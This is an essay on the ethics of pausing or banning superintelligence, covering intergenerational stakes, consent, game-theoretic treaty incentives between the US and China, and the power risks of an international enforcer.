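A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, while an 85-year-old has about a 10% chance. If both cared only about their own survival, the 20-year-old would wait a year for a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk and the 85-year-old would not. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain most from an early launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. He also worries that the people with influence over the decision will always be fairly young and healthy. They could keep postponing the launch, each time for good reasons of their own, until a temporary pause became permanent.

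Some theorists would give more votes to people with more at stake. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, examines several ways to do this, including one where everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses which decisions to use it on. But weighting votes doesn't settle the conflict between young and old. The 85-year-old has more to lose from a delay and the 20-year-old from a disaster, so officials would have to decide how likely each outcome is before they could weight the votes.

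A majority that forbids superintelligence may be denying a dying woman her only chance of a cure. She would have a strong complaint if the state banned a drug that endangered nobody else. Her complaint is weaker here because developing superintelligence to save her would expose eight billion people to a risk of death, and people in need of rescue do not usually have a right to endanger others without their consent. For example, a patient who needs a kidney may not take one from an unwilling donor, even though the donor would probably survive.

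Her claim still has some weight, and it gets stronger as the technology becomes safer. If the risk of catastrophe fell to one in a billion, a majority that kept the ban because it disliked robots would be treating her life as worth very little. While the risk remains high, the majority owes her a serious effort to find cures in other ways. Carlsmith thinks narrower AI systems, which can't pursue broad goals of their own, might deliver many of the same benefits, though he expects them to deliver less than their advocates hope.

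### Rivals who do not stop

A national vote to wait would achieve little if another country carried on. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the US and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, they would probably gain a couple of years.

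Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book on superintelligence with Nate Soares, argues for a treaty in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. If a product endangers only its willing customers, he would generally let them and the company decide. If it might kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries can make different rules and people can choose where to live. If it could kill people on the other side of the planet, as he thinks superintelligence could, countries should negotiate the rules internationally.

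Carlsmith argues that the race for superintelligence could resemble a *stag hunt* rather than the *prisoner's dilemma* that makes many people think a treaty between rival countries is hopeless. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter should go after the stag only if he expects the other to help.

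In Carlsmith's example, there is a 50% risk of extinction if a country rushes ahead alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. The result also depends on how much each government would hate a world led by the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gives a world it leads a score of 100, a world its rival leads 50, a shared world 75, and extinction zero. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The government's average scores are as follows:

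| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Rush | 50 | 35 |

The government does best by matching its rival, as in a stag hunt. If it scored a rival-led world at zero, the same as extinction, and a shared world at 50, rushing alone would score 50 and mutual restraint only 45. Rushing would then be better whatever the rival did, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. With these risks, and a shared world scored halfway between the other two, the game changes from one type to the other when the government scores a rival-led world at about 11. Leaders can prefer a treaty without liking or trusting each other, but only if they think losing the race would be clearly better than everyone dying.

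Governments also have to believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that a government that thinks extinction is impossible may rush ahead anyway. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord expects agreement to become more plausible as weaker systems make the threat visible. That may happen, but a government that waits for such evidence could act too late. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

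The public could lose the ability to refuse superintelligence before anyone asks for its consent. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 or more specialised chips to train may run on only a few. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a government could delete its own copies but might never be able to convince its rivals that none remained. A public that is still undecided therefore has a reason to support monitoring chips now, to preserve its ability to refuse.

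### Power in the hands of the enforcer

A treaty strong enough to stop every dangerous project would give great power to whoever ran it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the US and China would be the first members of the executive council governing the treaty. Together they have a little over a fifth of the world's population. Other powerful states might get seats later, but the drafters wanted few members so that the council could change the rules quickly. The treaty would ban large training runs, restrict some research, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than a small cluster of advanced chips outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is lower than if the AI race continues.

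Carlsmith explains why the danger is greater internationally than at home. The FAA can ground airliners without owning an airline, and a national AI regulator could similarly judge safety cases without controlling any AI, even if it sometimes favoured the companies it supervised. Rival countries have no such neutral judge. International inspectors would need to see an American system's secrets to approve it, and the Americans would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass them on. The countries could avoid this by building superintelligence in a single joint project, or one of them could become strong enough to impose restraint on the rest. In either case, whoever could stop everyone else's AI would also control the most powerful AI.

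The rest of the world would then be at the enforcer's mercy, the same complaint about domination that Maheshwari and Nyholm made against a company testing cars. A treaty that only stopped development would avoid creating a single all-powerful project. But Bostrom warns that development will continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries if enforcement is weak, and that complete enforcement will leave nowhere for anyone to show that the ban has become a mistake, so it may last forever.

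Racing also concentrates power, since the winner might be a single company or government that nobody could resist. Choosing the safest course for freedom therefore means weighing that risk against the powers a treaty would grant. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and having their powers expire unless members renew them. These safeguards would help most if adopted before the enforcer became so strong that it no longer needed anyone's agreement.

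### Consent to a ban

Supporters of a ban cannot demand the world's consent to superintelligence and then treat its consent to the ban as unnecessary. The all-subjected principle seems to require wider consent to a ban than to the technology. An American law permitting superintelligence would not coerce anyone in North Korea, but a treaty enforced by air strikes would. Yudkowsky says the allies should be willing to destroy a North Korean data centre if diplomacy failed. He argues that lawful force differs from banditry because people can predict and avoid it. This difference matters, but he accepts that predictable laws can still be unjust, and a country can know what would trigger an attack without having consented to the rule.

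If a ban required the same worldwide majority as a launch, deadlock would favour the companies, as it does in a divided legislature. If a treaty needed every country's signature, a single government that hoped to profit from the AI race could block it.

It makes more sense to require stronger consent for decisions that would do more damage if wrong and be harder to undo. Launching superintelligence would need the strongest consent, since a failure could kill everyone. A permanent worldwide ban would need consent nearly as strong, because it could result in tens of millions of deaths a year and leave its enforcers in power permanently. A national legislature could approve a two-year pause on the largest training runs by an ordinary majority, as with other laws. If a wider treaty followed, countries outside it should at least get a hearing and a route to membership before anyone used force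 against them.

A short pause could also lead to deaths, and its supporters should say so. If superintelligence was ready, safe and able to end most deaths at once, an unnecessary two-year pause would result in about 120 million preventable deaths. But legislators would have to vote again to extend the pause, so the people who could not wait would know when to make their case.
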